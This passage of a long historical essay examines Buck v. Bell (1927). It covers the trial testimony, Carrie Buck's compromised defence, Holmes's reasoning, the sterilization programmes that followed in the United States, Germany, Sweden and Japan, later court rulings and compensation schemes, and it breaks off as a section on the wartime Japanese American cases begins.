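Priddy gave the most practical testimony, which survives in a National Archives transcript, DocsTeach's *Testimony of Dr. A.S. Priddy from Hearing on Appeal* (1924). He testified that keeping Carrie until she could no longer have children would cost Virginia about $200 a year for thirty years. If he sterilized her, she could work, perhaps marry, and enjoy some liberty. He had 75 to 100 women in a similar position and a long waiting list for their beds. He said that patients did not object to the operation and that "they clamor for it." But the alternative he described was thirty years of confinement, which the state itself was imposing. He also understood that the Dobbses wanted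 Carrie back.

When Strode asked why Carrie's children would be defective, Priddy cited "the generally accepted theory of the laws of heredity". Even the simple one-gene theory that Punnett had tested did not make this probable. Priddy put the frequency of "feeble-mindedness" at 1 in 250. If one recessive gene caused it, √(1/250), or about 6%, of all copies of the gene would be defective. Carrie would always pass on a defective copy, but her child would have the condition only if the father passed one on too. A man drawn at random from the population would do so about one time in sixteen, a carrier half the time, and an affected man every time. The prediction depended on whom she married, and the court had only Priddy's guess that she would choose a man "of her own level".

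### What Whitehead left out

Whitehead asked the court to strike Laughlin's deposition from the record, and he made one witness explain what was "anti-social" about a schoolgirl's notes, but he called no witnesses. Lombardo found that Whitehead could have refuted much of the state's case with local records. Carrie's teacher had written "very good" for deportment and lessons the year before Carrie left school. Carrie had sung in two church choirs. Priddy had suggested that she was illegitimate, but her parents married in 1896, and Lombardo found no record of a divorce in the city or county before 1920, so Virginia law would have presumed her legitimate. Whitehead never questioned the Dobbses, who had contradicted themselves and had a family reputation to protect.

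One of Whitehead's exchanges with Priddy was worse than an omission. Priddy testified that he had sterilized eighty-odd patients, mostly in 1916 and 1917, for diseased tubes. In cross-examination, Whitehead suggested that most of the women Priddy had released who later married had been diseased, and Priddy agreed. Yet Whitehead himself had recommended the first of these operations to the board in 1916, when their stated purpose was sterilization.

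Whitehead was open about his connection with the Colony. When Priddy remarked that Whitehead knew two former patients, Whitehead told the stenographer to note that he knew them "through being a member of the Special Board of Directors". That statement is in the record that went to the U.S. Supreme Court.

Lombardo concludes that Whitehead "failed because he intended to fail". The friendships alone would not prove this in a small county where professional men all knew one another. Whitehead's conduct after the trial is better evidence. His opening brief in the state appeal was barely eight pages long, against forty-four from Strode. In December 1925, after Virginia's highest court had upheld the Act, he and Strode went together to the Colony's board. According to the minutes, they advised that the case was "in admirable shape" for the Supreme Court and that the Colony could hope for no more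 favourable situation. The secretary who summarised the meeting may have credited both men with something only Strode said. But Whitehead was meeting his client's opponent to discuss how well the appeal was going, which was a serious breach of duty whatever his motive.

Later evidence contradicts the state's claims about both Carrie and Vivian. Lombardo, who met Carrie late in her life, told Gould that she read newspapers daily and helped a friend with crossword puzzles. Mental health professionals who examined her found neither mental illness nor retardation. Vivian's school records, which Gould obtained from Lombardo, show that in four terms she earned mostly Bs and Cs, struggled with mathematics, repeated half a grade and made the honor roll in April 1931. She died the next year, aged eight, of an intestinal illness. Emma left few records, so the case that the state misjudged her is weaker.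 The old claims still circulate. *'Three Generations of Imbeciles are Enough'*, by Weinstein and Wild, states as fact that Carrie had a mental age of nine and an IQ of about 50.

These findings show that Virginia was wrong about Carrie even by the standards of its own law. They are not an argument against sterilizing someone who did fit the statute, but Lombardo warns readers not to take them as approval of doing so.

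### Holmes on procedure and findings

Priddy died in January 1925, and his successor, John Bell, became the defendant. The Supreme Court heard the case on April 22, 1927 and ruled ten days later. Whitehead argued more strongly there than he had in Virginia. He claimed a constitutional right to bodily integrity and warned that upholding the Act would leave no limit on a state's power to rid itself of people it thought unfit. He said such a ruling would replace the founders' constitution with "Plato's Republic".

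Holmes's opinion was five paragraphs long. He began by describing Carrie as a "feeble minded" woman with a "feeble minded" mother and child, and said the state had committed her "in due form". These statements followed the record, though a social worker had testified that officials filled in the commitment papers improperly in January.

Holmes then went through the Act's procedure at length. He had no doubt that the state had protected Carrie's rights and had followed every step with "scrupulous compliance". He described the steps accurately, and Whitehead had given him no procedural complaint to answer. But the safeguards depended on someone opposing Priddy in earnest. The board had approved eighteen petitions in a batch, and Whitehead, Carrie's lawyer, was a former board member.

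After finding the procedure sound, Holmes turned to Buck's objection to the law itself. Her side seemed to him to argue that nothing could ever justify a sterilization order, and certainly argued that Virginia's actual reasons did not. He immediately addressed the narrower argument, writing that, given the legislature's "general declarations" and the trial court's "specific findings", the justices "cannot say as matter of law that the grounds do not exist".

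The declarations were the recitals at the head of the Act, so Holmes was deferring here to the legislature, which had recited that heredity played "an important part" in transmitting insanity, idiocy, imbecility, epilepsy and crime. That list omitted "feeble-mindedness", the condition Priddy attributed to Carrie, although the Act's operative section included it. Legislators may have thought that "imbecility" covered it, but on a literal reading the recital Holmes relied on did not apply to her supposed condition. Heredity could also play "an important part" in a condition without any given patient's child being likely to inherit it.

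Accepting the circuit court's findings was a more ordinary kind of deference. Appeal courts usually leave findings of fact alone when nothing in the record contradicts them, and Whitehead had put in no contrary evidence. But Holmes called the findings "specific", and they were less specific than that suggests. The Act required a board to find that an inmate was "the probable potential parent of socially inadequate offspring", that the operation would not harm her health, and that it would serve her welfare and society's. The Colony's board had copied this language into its order about Carrie, and the circuit court repeated it in its judgment, so Holmes was in effect deferring to the statute's own test.

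Holmes finished the sentence by saying of the grounds that, "if they exist, they justify the result". Neither the legislature's recitals nor the trial court's findings could settle for him whether they did. The constitutional question in the case was whether a real risk of "socially inadequate" children is a good enough reason to operate on someone against her will. Holmes answered it himself and gave his reasons in the sentences that followed.

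### Soldiers and vaccination

Holmes, who had fought in the Civil War, first compared sterilization to military service. If the state can call on "the best citizens" to give their lives for the public welfare, he argued, it can surely ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State". The comparison also answered the broader claim that nothing could justify the operation, because the constitution lets the state demand even more.

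The comparison to a military draft shows that bodily liberty is not absolute. But the same argument would permit the state to take an eye or a kidney from people it considered a burden, because almost anything short of death is a lesser sacrifice than death. A draft also meets a need for soldiers and does not rest on a finding that the people drafted should not have children.

Several claims in this passage go beyond what the legislature recited or the trial court found. Holmes wrote that sterilization would keep the country from "being swamped with incompetence", and that without it society would have to execute the patients' children for crime or let them starve. The nearest support was Priddy's prediction of an "incalculable number" of defective descendants. Holmes also wrote that patients often did not feel that the operation was a sacrifice, which may reflect Priddy's remark that they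 clamoured for it.

His only precedent was *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Massachusetts let local boards of health require vaccination when they thought it necessary for public health or safety, and an adult who refused had to pay five dollars. In February 1902, when smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, the city's board ordered residents to get vaccinated. Jacobson refused. At trial, he offered to prove that an earlier vaccination had made him seriously ill and that his son had suffered similarly, but the judge excluded all his evidence as immaterial.

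The Supreme Court upheld Jacobson's conviction by seven votes to two, according to *The Legacy of Jacobson v Massachusetts* (2005). It held that the legislature, not the courts, should decide "in the first instance" whether vaccination was the best way to prevent smallpox. The Court also said that a state could not use this power in an "arbitrary and oppressive manner", and it limited its ruling to adults who were fit to be vaccinated. The justices noted that Massachusetts's highest court had not held that a person must be vaccinated even if it would seriously injure or kill him.

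On deference, *Buck* is a fairly short step from *Jacobson*. Both legislatures had relied on a disputed medical judgment, and in both cases the intrusion on one person's body was meant to protect others. Strode could argue that if the legislature, not a judge, must weigh the evidence against vaccination, the same is true of the evidence against eugenics. Holmes had already cited *Jacobson* in his *Lochner* dissent as an example of a permissible limit on liberty, according to *Jacobson v Mass*, an edited version of the case.

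But the case had not decided whether a state could operate on someone by force. The penalty was a fine, although the court could hold Jacobson until he paid. According to the case report, his lawyers told the justices that no state forcibly vaccinated anyone. The danger also differed, because an unvaccinated person can infect neighbours within weeks, whereas Virginia feared harm from children who might never exist, and nobody had established that this condition was inherited. Cambridge's order applied to all residents except children whom a doctor certified as unfit, and vaccination protects the recipient. Priddy testified that Carrie was perfectly healthy. The operation would permanently end her ability to have children, and the only benefit he could offer her was release from the Colony.

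Holmes discussed none of these differences. He wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination "is broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". That is true only if the principle lets a state intrude on anyone's body whenever its legislature thinks the public will benefit. A principle that broad would remove the limits set in *Jacobson* and allow states to sterilize people with tuberculosis, as Justice Garrison had worried in New Jersey. Laughlin had already proposed the comparison with vaccination in his 1922 book, and Strode had adopted it for the Virginia case.

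The next sentence, which came from neither the legislature nor the trial court, is the one people remember the case for: "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Lombardo points out that even the doctors who wanted to sterilize Carrie had not called her or Emma an imbecile. Priddy classed Carrie as a "moron", a milder grade in the terminology of the time. Gould, using a different cut-off, thinks both women's reported mental ages did fall in the "imbecile" range. The only evidence about Vivian was Wilhelm's impression of her as a baby.

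### The objection that had defeated other laws

Strode had expected equal protection to be the most difficult issue, and Holmes dealt with it in four sentences. He called such complaints "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments". He wrote that a law does enough if it sets a policy, applies it to everyone it covers, and extends it to similar people as fast as its means allow.

Letting a legislature address one part of a problem first is generally sensible. A city that can afford to inspect only restaurants this year should not have to wait until it can also afford to inspect every school and hospital. Holmes deferred to the legislature's choice of where to begin, but the state courts had asked why a legislature would begin with inmates, who had little chance to have children.

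Holmes answered that sterilized inmates could leave and others could take their beds, so "the equality aimed at will be more nearly reached". Priddy had described this turnover at trial. The turnover explains why a state might start with inmates, since confinement gave it control over them and a reason to want them out. Holmes's reasoning also means the Act would become more equal as the Colony sterilized more people. Even then, it could reach only those whom officials chose to commit, and Carrie's commitment began because her foster parents wanted a pregnant girl out of the house.

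### Holmes's letters and Butler's dissent

Holmes's other writing shows that he approved of the law he upheld. In a 1915 essay, "Ideals and Doubts", he dismissed the hope that changes to property could regenerate society and wrote instead of "taking in hand life and trying to build a race". Soon after the ruling, he told his friend Harold Laski, the English political theorist, that upholding a law "for sterilizing imbeciles" had made him feel he was "getting near to the first principle of real reform". Cohen quotes this letter as evidence that Holmes took satisfaction in the case.

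The essay and the letter help to separate the deference in the opinion from Holmes's own views. "Cannot say as matter of law" is how a judge writes when he is leaving a policy to others. The passages about soldiers, starving offspring and three generations are much closer to the essay. This doesn't prove that his views decided his vote, because a judge can sincerely defer to a law he likes. But it does rule out the reading that he privately disliked the Act and felt bound to apply it.

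Seven justices joined Holmes's opinion. Chief Justice William Howard Taft praised Holmes's "quickness" and brilliance in a private letter a few days later. Only Pierce Butler dissented, without writing an opinion.

Historians usually attribute Butler's vote to his Catholicism, as Lombardo notes. That is plausible, but Butler gave no reasons in the case. He might have agreed with the state courts about equal protection, or thought the operation exceeded the police power. Dissenting without an opinion was less unusual then than it is now, and Weinstein and Wild trace the custom back to Chief Justice John Marshall. Holmes, as a judge in Massachusetts, had written that he almost always deferred in silence when he failed to persuade his colleagues. Because of this custom, no justice wrote an argument against the ruling.

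Whitehead first challenged the science after he had lost, when he asked the Court in June 1927 to rehear the case. He wrote that competent medical and sociological authorities denied that sterilization had the benefits claimed for it. He also attacked the comparison with vaccination, arguing that the Virginia operation was a permanent mutilation. Lombardo suspects that Whitehead was trying to placate people outraged by the ruling, and takes the petition as proof that he had known the best arguments all along.

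The Court refused to rehear the case on October 10. Bell sterilized Carrie Buck in the Colony's infirmary nine days later, then sent her to work as a domestic helper for a family in Bland, Virginia. He could still recall her to the Colony if anyone complained of her behaviour.

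## Sterilization after the ruling, 1927 to today

Virginia's state hospitals sterilized nobody under the 1924 Act while they waited for the Supreme Court to rule. Ten years after the ruling, they had sterilized more than a thousand people, Cohen reports. Carrie Buck's half-sister Doris was one of the early patients. The staff told her they were treating her appendix, and she and her husband tried for years to have a child.

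*Revisiting the Three Generations of Imbeciles* (O, 2015) lists twenty-five states that had adopted a sterilization statute before *Buck*, though New Jersey and New York no longer had theirs by then. Seven states adopted their first after the ruling, bringing the number that ever adopted one to thirty-two: Arizona, Georgia, Mississippi, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Vermont and West Virginia. Kentucky's legislators still rejected a bill, and Catholic opponents in Colorado defeated four in a row.

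National totals come mostly from eugenics organizations, which relied on what hospitals reported to them. O gives their cumulative counts for 1921, 1945 and 1964, and DNA Learning Center's *Hospital at the Viriginia Colony* gives rounder figures for the years on either side of the ruling. Dividing each increase by the number of years it covers gives a rough annual rate.

| Year | Recorded sterilizations to date | Average per year since the previous row |
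|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 3,233 | |
| 1927 | about 6,000 | about 460 |
| 1935 | more than 21,000 | about 1,900 |
| 1945 | 43,791 | about 2,300 |
| 1964 | 63,678 | about 1,050 |

Cohen puts the final total of sterilizations at between sixty and seventy thousand. Wellerstein (2011), in *States of Eugenics*, calls the published numbers "misleadingly precise", because hospitals no doubt did not report many operations. Doctors also sterilized people in states that had no statute, including Illinois, Texas and Ohio.

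Wellerstein counts 20,108 sterilizations in California by 1964, nearly as many as in the next four states combined: Virginia (7,162), North Carolina (6,297), Michigan (3,786) and Georgia (3,284). Estimates for Virginia run as high as 8,300.

### How far *Buck* caused the rise

The size of the increase in sterilizations depends on the years compared. Cohen counts 322 operations in institutions in 1925 and 2,362 in 1928 and 1929 together, which more than triples the annual rate. American Heritage reports that the annual average rose tenfold, from 230 to almost 2,300.

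There is good reason to think the ruling caused part of this. In the early 1920s, hospital doctors had told Laughlin that they were afraid to use their states' sterilization laws because a court might strike down the law and leave them open to a suit for malpractice or mayhem. *Buck* removed most of that risk for doctors in any state that copied Virginia's procedure. It also changed what eugenicists recommended. In the 1918 edition of their textbook *Applied Eugenics*, Paul Popenoe and Roswell Johnson gave sterilization seven pages and preferred to keep people in institutions. In 1933 they gave it a new chapter and cited Holmes.

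California helps test whether *Buck* mattered, because its doctors had never waited for the Supreme Court. Its attorney general endorsed sterilization in 1910, and its statute gave patients no appeal. If *Buck* mattered, the growth should have come mainly from other states, and it did. California's share of recorded operations fell from almost 80% in 1921 to almost half by the mid-1930s and less than a third by 1964, while the total for all other states rose from about 700 to about 43,500.

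Some of that growth would have happened without the ruling. Michigan's highest court had upheld a revised law two years before *Buck*, and several states had passed new statutes in the early 1920s. The Depression strained hospital budgets, which strengthened Priddy's argument that sterilization would free beds. Surgeons also found easier ways to sterilize women. The ruling probably explains much of the rise outside California but very little of the rise within it.

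Even under a secure law, the number of people sterilized varied from hospital to hospital. California's statute let each superintendent decide, and Wellerstein shows that they used this power very differently. Fred Butler, who ran the Sonoma State Home from 1918 to 1949, wanted patients sterilized before they left, and his institution accounted for 5,530 operations by 1950. At Stockton, Fred Clark believed that vasectomies improved men's mental health, a theory most eugenicists doubted. Leonard Stocking of Agnews thought heredity mattered little in psychology, and his hospital recorded 799 operations, though it was larger than Sonoma for most of the period.

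### Who the surgeons operated on

Men made up about 53% of recorded sterilizations through 1927, but women made up 67% over the next five years. Hospitals admitted many of these women solely to sterilize and release them, as Priddy had proposed at Carrie Buck's trial. Most patients were poor. A 1938 report on Virginia's first thousand operations, quoted in the University of Vermont's *Virginia*, classed 812 of the patients as coming from impoverished families.

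Many of those sterilized were very young. Tabery, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah*, assembled records of 830 people whom Utah's institutions sterilized between 1925 and 1974. Among those whose age was recorded, the most common age group was fifteen to nineteen. Fifty-one patients were younger than fifteen, including one under ten.

None of the main statutes mentioned race, but officials in some states applied them unequally. *Disproportionate Sterilization of Latinos Under California's Eugenic Sterilization Program, 1920-1945* (2018) used 17,362 forms on which California institutions recommended patients for sterilization. After adjustment for age and year, the rate was 23% higher for Latino men and 59% higher for Latina women than for other patients of the same sex. In *Racialization and Reproduction* (2023), Kaniecki, Novak and colleagues found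 that women born in Asia had twice the rate of women born in the United States. A recommendation form does not prove that the patient was sterilized. Earlier research found that North Carolina sterilized Black people disproportionately. In Virginia, by contrast, 22% of the people sterilized were Black, close to their share of the population.

The official reason for the operations shifted from heredity to fitness for parenthood. By 1930 Butler was writing that at Sonoma "we practically disregard whether they are the hereditary or non-hereditary type", because he thought "feeble-minded" mothers could rarely care for children. Utah's legislators made the same change openly in 1961. As the genetic argument collapsed, they rewrote their statute so that officials needed to show only that someone was unlikely to be a fit parent. Sterilization could therefore continue even after the complete failure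 of the factual belief that had supported it, and to which the Court had deferred in 1927.

### Footnote four and *Skinner v. Oklahoma*

Eleven years after *Buck*, the Supreme Court suggested that some laws deserve less deference than others. *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) concerned a federal ban on shipping across state lines "filled milk", skimmed milk with a cheaper fat added. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, who had joined Holmes's opinion in *Buck*, wrote the opinion upholding the ban. He wrote that judges should presume that an ordinary commercial regulation has a rational basis.

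In the opinion's fourth footnote, Stone listed situations in which that presumption might be weaker. A law might on its face violate a specific guarantee, such as freedom of speech. It might restrict the political process by which people normally get bad laws repealed, for instance by limiting the right to vote. Or it might target a religious, national or racial minority. Prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities", he wrote, can stop ordinary politics from protecting them, and judges may then need to examine such laws more closely.

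This was a tentative remark in a case about milk, and only three other justices joined that part of the opinion. But it addressed the weak point in Thayer's theory, its reliance on voters to protect people such as the inmates of the Virginia Colony.

Pierce Butler, the lone dissenter in *Buck*, agreed with the result in *Carolene Products* but wrote separately that the milk company should be free to prove at trial that Congress was wrong to call its product harmful. Carrie Buck's lawyer had never tried to prove Virginia's theory of heredity wrong.

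The Court returned to sterilization in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma had passed a law in 1935 to sterilize "habitual criminals", meaning people with three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude". Jack Skinner had stolen chickens once and committed armed robbery twice. The law gave him a jury trial, but the judge told the jurors to decide only whether a vasectomy would damage his general health. He had no chance to argue that his children would not inherit a tendency to crime. Oklahoma's highest court upheld the order by five votes to four.

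The statute exempted embezzlement, tax offences, political offences and violations of the liquor laws. Justice William O. Douglas's majority opinion focused on embezzlement. A clerk who takes more than twenty dollars from his employer's till commits embezzlement, while a stranger who takes the same sum commits larceny. Oklahoma punished both crimes with the same fines and imprisonment, but after three convictions it could sterilize only the thief. In some cases the distinction depended on when the offender had decided to keep the property. The state offered no evidence that thieves pass on a trait that embezzlers lack.

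Under the lenient test Holmes had used, this might not have mattered, because a legislature could reasonably think robbers more dangerous than dishonest clerks. Douglas even conceded the state "that large deference which the rule of the foregoing cases requires" (Open Casebook, *Skinner v. State of Oklahoma (1942)*). The outcome changed because of the importance of what Skinner stood to lose. The U.S. Supreme Court called having children a basic right, and Douglas wrote that a law permanently depriving some people of it required "strict scrutiny" of the line it drew. Writing in June 1942, he also warned that in evil or reckless hands the power to sterilize could make whole groups disappear.

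*Buck* remained good law because Douglas distinguished it without asking whether Holmes had been right. He quoted Holmes's remark that sterilizing inmates would free their places for others, and noted that Oklahoma's law had no such saving feature.

Chief Justice Stone agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He doubted that equal protection required a state to include every kind of criminal at once if it could sterilize criminals on the theory that crime is inherited. He objected instead that Skinner had no hearing on whether his own tendencies were inheritable. He cited *Buck* to show that a state could sterilize someone after a proper inquiry. Justice Robert Jackson came closest to challenging the practice itself. He wrote that there are limits to how far a majority "may conduct biological experiments at the expense of the dignity" of a minority, but he declined to say what they were.

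In an interview decades later, Douglas said he had believed sterilization laws were constitutional if they had careful safeguards. Skinner had also argued that scientists did not support the claim that criminality is inherited. The Court did not rule on that point. Such a ruling would have threatened every sterilization statute in the country.

### Later courts and the legal status of *Buck*

*Skinner* did little to slow sterilizations at hospitals. Institutions reported 1,183 operations in 1944, 1,476 in 1946 and 1,526 in 1950. The decision left states free to sterilize people for "feeble-mindedness", and most did not need a law like Oklahoma's to do so.

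State courts were still upholding sterilization laws in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1968 Nebraska's Supreme Court ruled against Gloria Cavitt, a mother of eight whom officials would release from a state home only if she was sterilized. The legislature repealed the law the following year, before the U.S. Supreme Court could review it. North Carolina's Supreme Court upheld a statute in *In re Moore* in 1976. The court required strong evidence and a full hearing, but it also held that the public had a right to prevent the birth of children who would become a burden on the state. A federal court upheld most of the same statute that year.

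The U.S. Supreme Court cited *Buck* in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), along with the vaccination case *Jacobson*, as authority that people do not have an unlimited right to control their own bodies. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), it held that a woman could not sue the Indiana judge who had approved her mother's request to sterilize her when she was fifteen. The judge had held no hearing and appointed nobody to speak for the girl, who thought she was having her appendix out. The justices did not approve of this, but they ruled that he was immune from suit because his approval was a judicial act.

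In 1980 a group of people whom Virginia had sterilized at the Colony and other hospitals sued the state. A federal judge dismissed their claim that the sterilizations themselves were unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court had upheld the statute in *Buck*. He let them proceed with their claim that officials had never told them what the surgery was. The state settled in 1985 and agreed to help former patients find out what operation they had undergone.

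The modern citation of *Buck* that is most often noticed is in *Vaughn v. Ruoff* (2001). A Missouri social worker had told Margaret Vaughn, a mother with a mild intellectual disability, that sterilization would improve her chances of getting her children back from state care. After she had the operation, officials told her they would seek to end her parental rights. A federal appeals court cited *Buck* and wrote that "involuntary sterilization is not always unconstitutional". Cohen offers that line as evidence that *Buck* is still good law. The court nevertheless let Vaughn's suit go ahead, because nobody had given her any procedural protection. It also described *Buck* as requiring a compelling reason and means closely fitted to it, though Holmes had required neither.

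The Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck*. A state that re-enacted the 1924 Act would probably lose in court, since the right recognized in *Skinner* would force it to prove its claims about heredity. That protection is based on the importance of having children rather than on footnote four, because the Court refused in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985) to apply heightened scrutiny to laws that single out people with intellectual disabilities. Laws that burden them in other ways still receive rational basis review, although the Court struck down the zoning decision in *Cleburne* even under that lenient test.

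### How the programmes ended

California's programme collapsed without a court ruling or a public campaign. Recorded operations fell by 80% between 1951 and 1952. Butler had retired in 1949 from Sonoma, which was then performing 53% of the state's sterilizations. A new director of mental hygiene wanted control over the superintendents, and a 1951 revision of the statute, made partly to bring the law into line with *Buck*, gave patients notice and an appeal. Officials considered the practice out of date and wanted more paperwork before approving it. Wellerstein found no sign that they were thinking of Nazi Germany or of a right to have children.

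Virginia was still sterilizing more than a hundred people a year in 1958. In 1961 a legislative advisory council recommended no change to the statute, saying there had been "no substantial complaint". Most of the people with reason to complain were patients, and many did not know they had been sterilized.

Public attitudes to disability changed in the 1960s, and at least fifteen states repealed their sterilization laws between 1965 and 1979. Virginia's legislature repealed the 1924 Act in 1974 and removed the last provisions on hereditary mental illness in 1979. California also repealed its law in 1979. Oregon ordered its last forced sterilization in 1981 and abolished its board two years later.

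Federal money also paid for sterilizations outside the eugenics statutes. In June 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilized two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were fourteen and twelve. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the consent form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. In the lawsuit that followed, Judge Gerhard Gesell found in 1974 that federal programmes were paying for the sterilization of 100,000 to 150,000 poor people a year. Officials had pressed an unknown number of them to agree by threatening to withdraw their welfare benefits.

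Gesell barred the use of federal family planning money to sterilize minors or people incapable of consenting. Federal rules issued in 1978 also require a patient to be at least twenty-one and mentally competent, to sign a detailed form, and usually to wait thirty days. They forbid federal payment for sterilizing anyone confined in an institution, but they do not stop a state from paying for an operation with its own money. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* recounts how journalists found in 2013 that doctors had sterilized at least 144 women in California's prisons between 2005 and 2012 without proper consent.

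### Apologies and payments

Virginia's governor apologized on May 2, 2002, the seventy-fifth anniversary of the ruling. The governors of Oregon, North Carolina, South Carolina and California also apologized within the next year, and Vermont's legislature followed in 2021. By 2023, only three states had offered any payment.

| State | First law used | Law repealed | Compensation approved | Enactment to repeal | Repeal to compensation | Payment to each survivor |
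|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 1929 | 2003 | 2013 | 74 years | 10 years | about $45,000 |
| Virginia | 1924 | 1974 | 2015 | 50 years | 41 years | $25,000 |
| California | 1909 | 1979 | 2021 | 70 years | 42 years | $35,000 |

North Carolina's second interval is misleadingly short because the state kept a law allowing judges to authorize sterilization until 2003. Its Eugenics Board had stopped ordering operations by the mid-1970s, and the legislature abolished the board in 1977, so survivors waited nearly forty years for compensation after the main programme ended.

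The payments also reached few of the people who had been sterilized. North Carolina divided $10 million among 220 of the roughly 7,600 people its programme had sterilized. Claimants had to have been alive on June 30, 2013, and the state turned away people whose operations local officials had arranged without the board. California set aside $4.5 million for payments and included women sterilized in its prisons, but it approved only a little over a hundred claims. Records were missing, many survivors were hard to find, and most of the people sterilized had died. Utah had neither apologized nor paid anyone by 2023. That year, Tabery and colleagues estimated that about 54 people sterilized under its programme were still alive, with an average age of 78.

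### Laws that still allow a court to order it

The National Women's Law Center has counted thirty-one states, plus Washington, D.C., whose laws let a judge authorize the sterilization of a disabled person without their consent. They include Connecticut, Georgia, Maine, Oregon, Utah, Vermont and Virginia. Usually a parent or guardian petitions, and the judge must find that the disabled person cannot make the decision.

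Virginia's present law requires that the patient be unable to give informed consent, need contraception, be unable to use any other method, and be permanently unable to raise a child. It does not mention heredity or the cost to taxpayers. Supporters of such laws argue that a complete ban would deny some disabled people an operation that others can choose freely. Disability advocates answer that the person requesting the operation is often the one whose life it would make easier, and that judges tend to believe guardians. The test of fitness to raise a child also resembles the one Utah adopted in 1961 to keep its programme going. A judge now has to apply the test to one person at a time, and in most states a lawyer represents the other side, so patients have considerably more protection than Carrie Buck had in practice.

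### Germany's law and its American models

Germany's cabinet adopted the Law for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring on July 14, 1933. It covered "feeble-mindedness", schizophrenia, epilepsy, blindness, deafness, severe deformity and alcoholism, among other conditions. Laughlin printed a translation and wrote that the text "reads almost like the 'American model sterilization law'". Heidelberg University gave him an honorary doctorate in 1936.

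He had reason both to be proud and to exaggerate. German officials studied American statutes and cited California's operations as evidence that a large programme was practicable. The American example gave the Nazis a model and a respectable precedent. It is harder to argue that they would have done nothing without it, because Germany had its own eugenics movement and Prussian officials had drafted a voluntary sterilization law in 1932.

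The German procedure was formally careful, as Laughlin's was. A Hereditary Health Court of one judge and two doctors heard each case, and the patient could appeal. In 1934 these courts ordered sterilization in 56,244 of the 64,499 cases they decided, or 87%. Unlike most American laws, the German law applied to the whole population, and doctors who failed to report a candidate could be fined. Estimates of the total number of people sterilized range from about 350,000 to more than 400,000.

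According to Kaelber's *Eugenics*, Germany sterilized 75 to 80 people a year for every 100,000 residents between 1934 and 1939. Delaware reached 18 at its peak, and Virginia about 13. Kaelber thinks this gap, though large, is smaller than one might expect between a totalitarian state and a democratic one.

After the war, American prosecutors at Nuremberg charged Otto Hofmann, an SS general, with crimes that included sterilization. His defence submitted a German survey of foreign sterilization laws that quoted *Buck*. The survey misdated the ruling to 1926, and the translation back into English garbled Holmes's prose, but it was still clear that the US Supreme Court had upheld compulsory sterilization. The tribunal still sentenced Hofmann to twenty-five years.

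### Sweden and Japan

Sweden passed its first sterilization law in 1934 and widened it in 1941 to cover people with an "asocial way of life". By the time parliament repealed the system in 1975, doctors had performed about 63,000 sterilizations, more than 90% of them on women, in a country of six to eight million people. Many were voluntary, but a government commission later judged that about 21,000 people had been sterilized by force and another 6,000 under pressure, for instance as a condition of leaving an institution or having an abortion. Even counting only those 27,000, Sweden's per-capita total was several times the American one.

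Swedish courts played almost no part in this. In theory they could disregard an unconstitutional statute, but they had never used that power against an act of parliament. When Sweden wrote the power into its constitution in 1979, it told judges to set aside such an act only if the error was "manifest", a requirement that was very close to Thayer's rule and lasted until 2011. An elected parliament therefore created Sweden's programme with no serious check from judges, and an elected parliament ended it after forty-one years. Victims were offered compensation of 175,000 kronor each in 1999, after a newspaper investigation.

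Japan's constitution already provided for judicial review when its parliament unanimously passed the Eugenic Protection Law in 1948. Doctors could ask a local committee to approve the sterilization of people with listed hereditary conditions, and later of some people with non-hereditary conditions. Ministry guidance in 1953 allowed staff to use restraint, anaesthetics or deception. Doctors sterilized about 25,000 people, some 16,500 of them without consent. Parliament removed the eugenic provisions in 1996, but no victim sued until 2018.

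The first courts to rule against Japan's sterilization law gave the plaintiffs little help, because they held that the twenty-year limit on claims had expired. Parliament apologized in 2019 and offered survivors 3.2 million yen each. On July 3, 2024, all fifteen justices of the Supreme Court held that the law's sterilization provision, repealed twenty-eight years earlier, had been unconstitutional from the start because it violated personal liberty and equality. They also refused to let the state rely on the time limit. It was only the thirteenth time since the war that the court had held a statutory provision unconstitutional.

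Parliament responded in October 2024 with a much larger scheme, which opened on January 17, 2025. It pays each person sterilized 15 million yen (about $100,000 at the time), on top of the earlier 3.2 million. Spouses receive 5 million, and people who underwent abortions under the law receive 2 million. Families can claim if the victim has died. Because hospitals destroyed or lost many records, the reviewing panel accepts testimony that is plausible and not clearly unreasonable.

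Japan had received 2,847 compensation claims and made 2,061 awards by the end of September 2026, according to official figures in *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定 本人の補償金は8件 9月末の累計認定は2061件* (春夏冬, 2026). Only 933 of the awards were the 15 million yen payment to a living victim. Those 933 recipients, 694 of them women, are under 4% of the people Japan sterilized. New claims had fallen to 42 in September, and the deadline is January 2030. On October 22 the review panel approved 23 claims, rejected 18 and postponed 8. It has lengthened its meetings from three hours to four after victims' groups complained of delays.

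## The wartime Japanese American cases, 1942 to 1944

In the Japanese American cases, the government asked the Supreme Court to accept a general's beliefs about loyalty, as it had accepted a legislature's beliefs about heredity in *Buck*. The general formed his beliefs in the first months of the war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, and by mid-February it had taken Guam, Hong Kong, Manila and Singapore. About 112,000 people of Japanese descent lived in California, Oregon and Washington, and roughly two-thirds of them were American citizens by birth.

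The others were immigrants, who could not become citizens and so could not vote. Federal law had long limited naturalization to white people and people of African descent, and in *Ozawa v. United States* (1922) the Supreme Court held that this excluded immigrants from Japan. Their American-born children could vote from the age of twenty-one, but many were younger. Thayer had relied on voters to correct their lawmakers' mistakes, but most of the people the army was about to remove had no vote.

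### From Executive Order 9066 to the camps

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the first of the wartime orders on February 19, 1942. The order, reproduced in the National Archives' *Executive Order 9066*, let the secretary of war and his commanders mark out military areas "from which any or all persons may be excluded", but named no ethnic group. Lobbyists from the western states, many of them acting for business competitors or nativist groups, had pressed for the removal of Japanese Americans. Justice Department officials had objected on constitutional and ethical grounds, so the army took on the removal.

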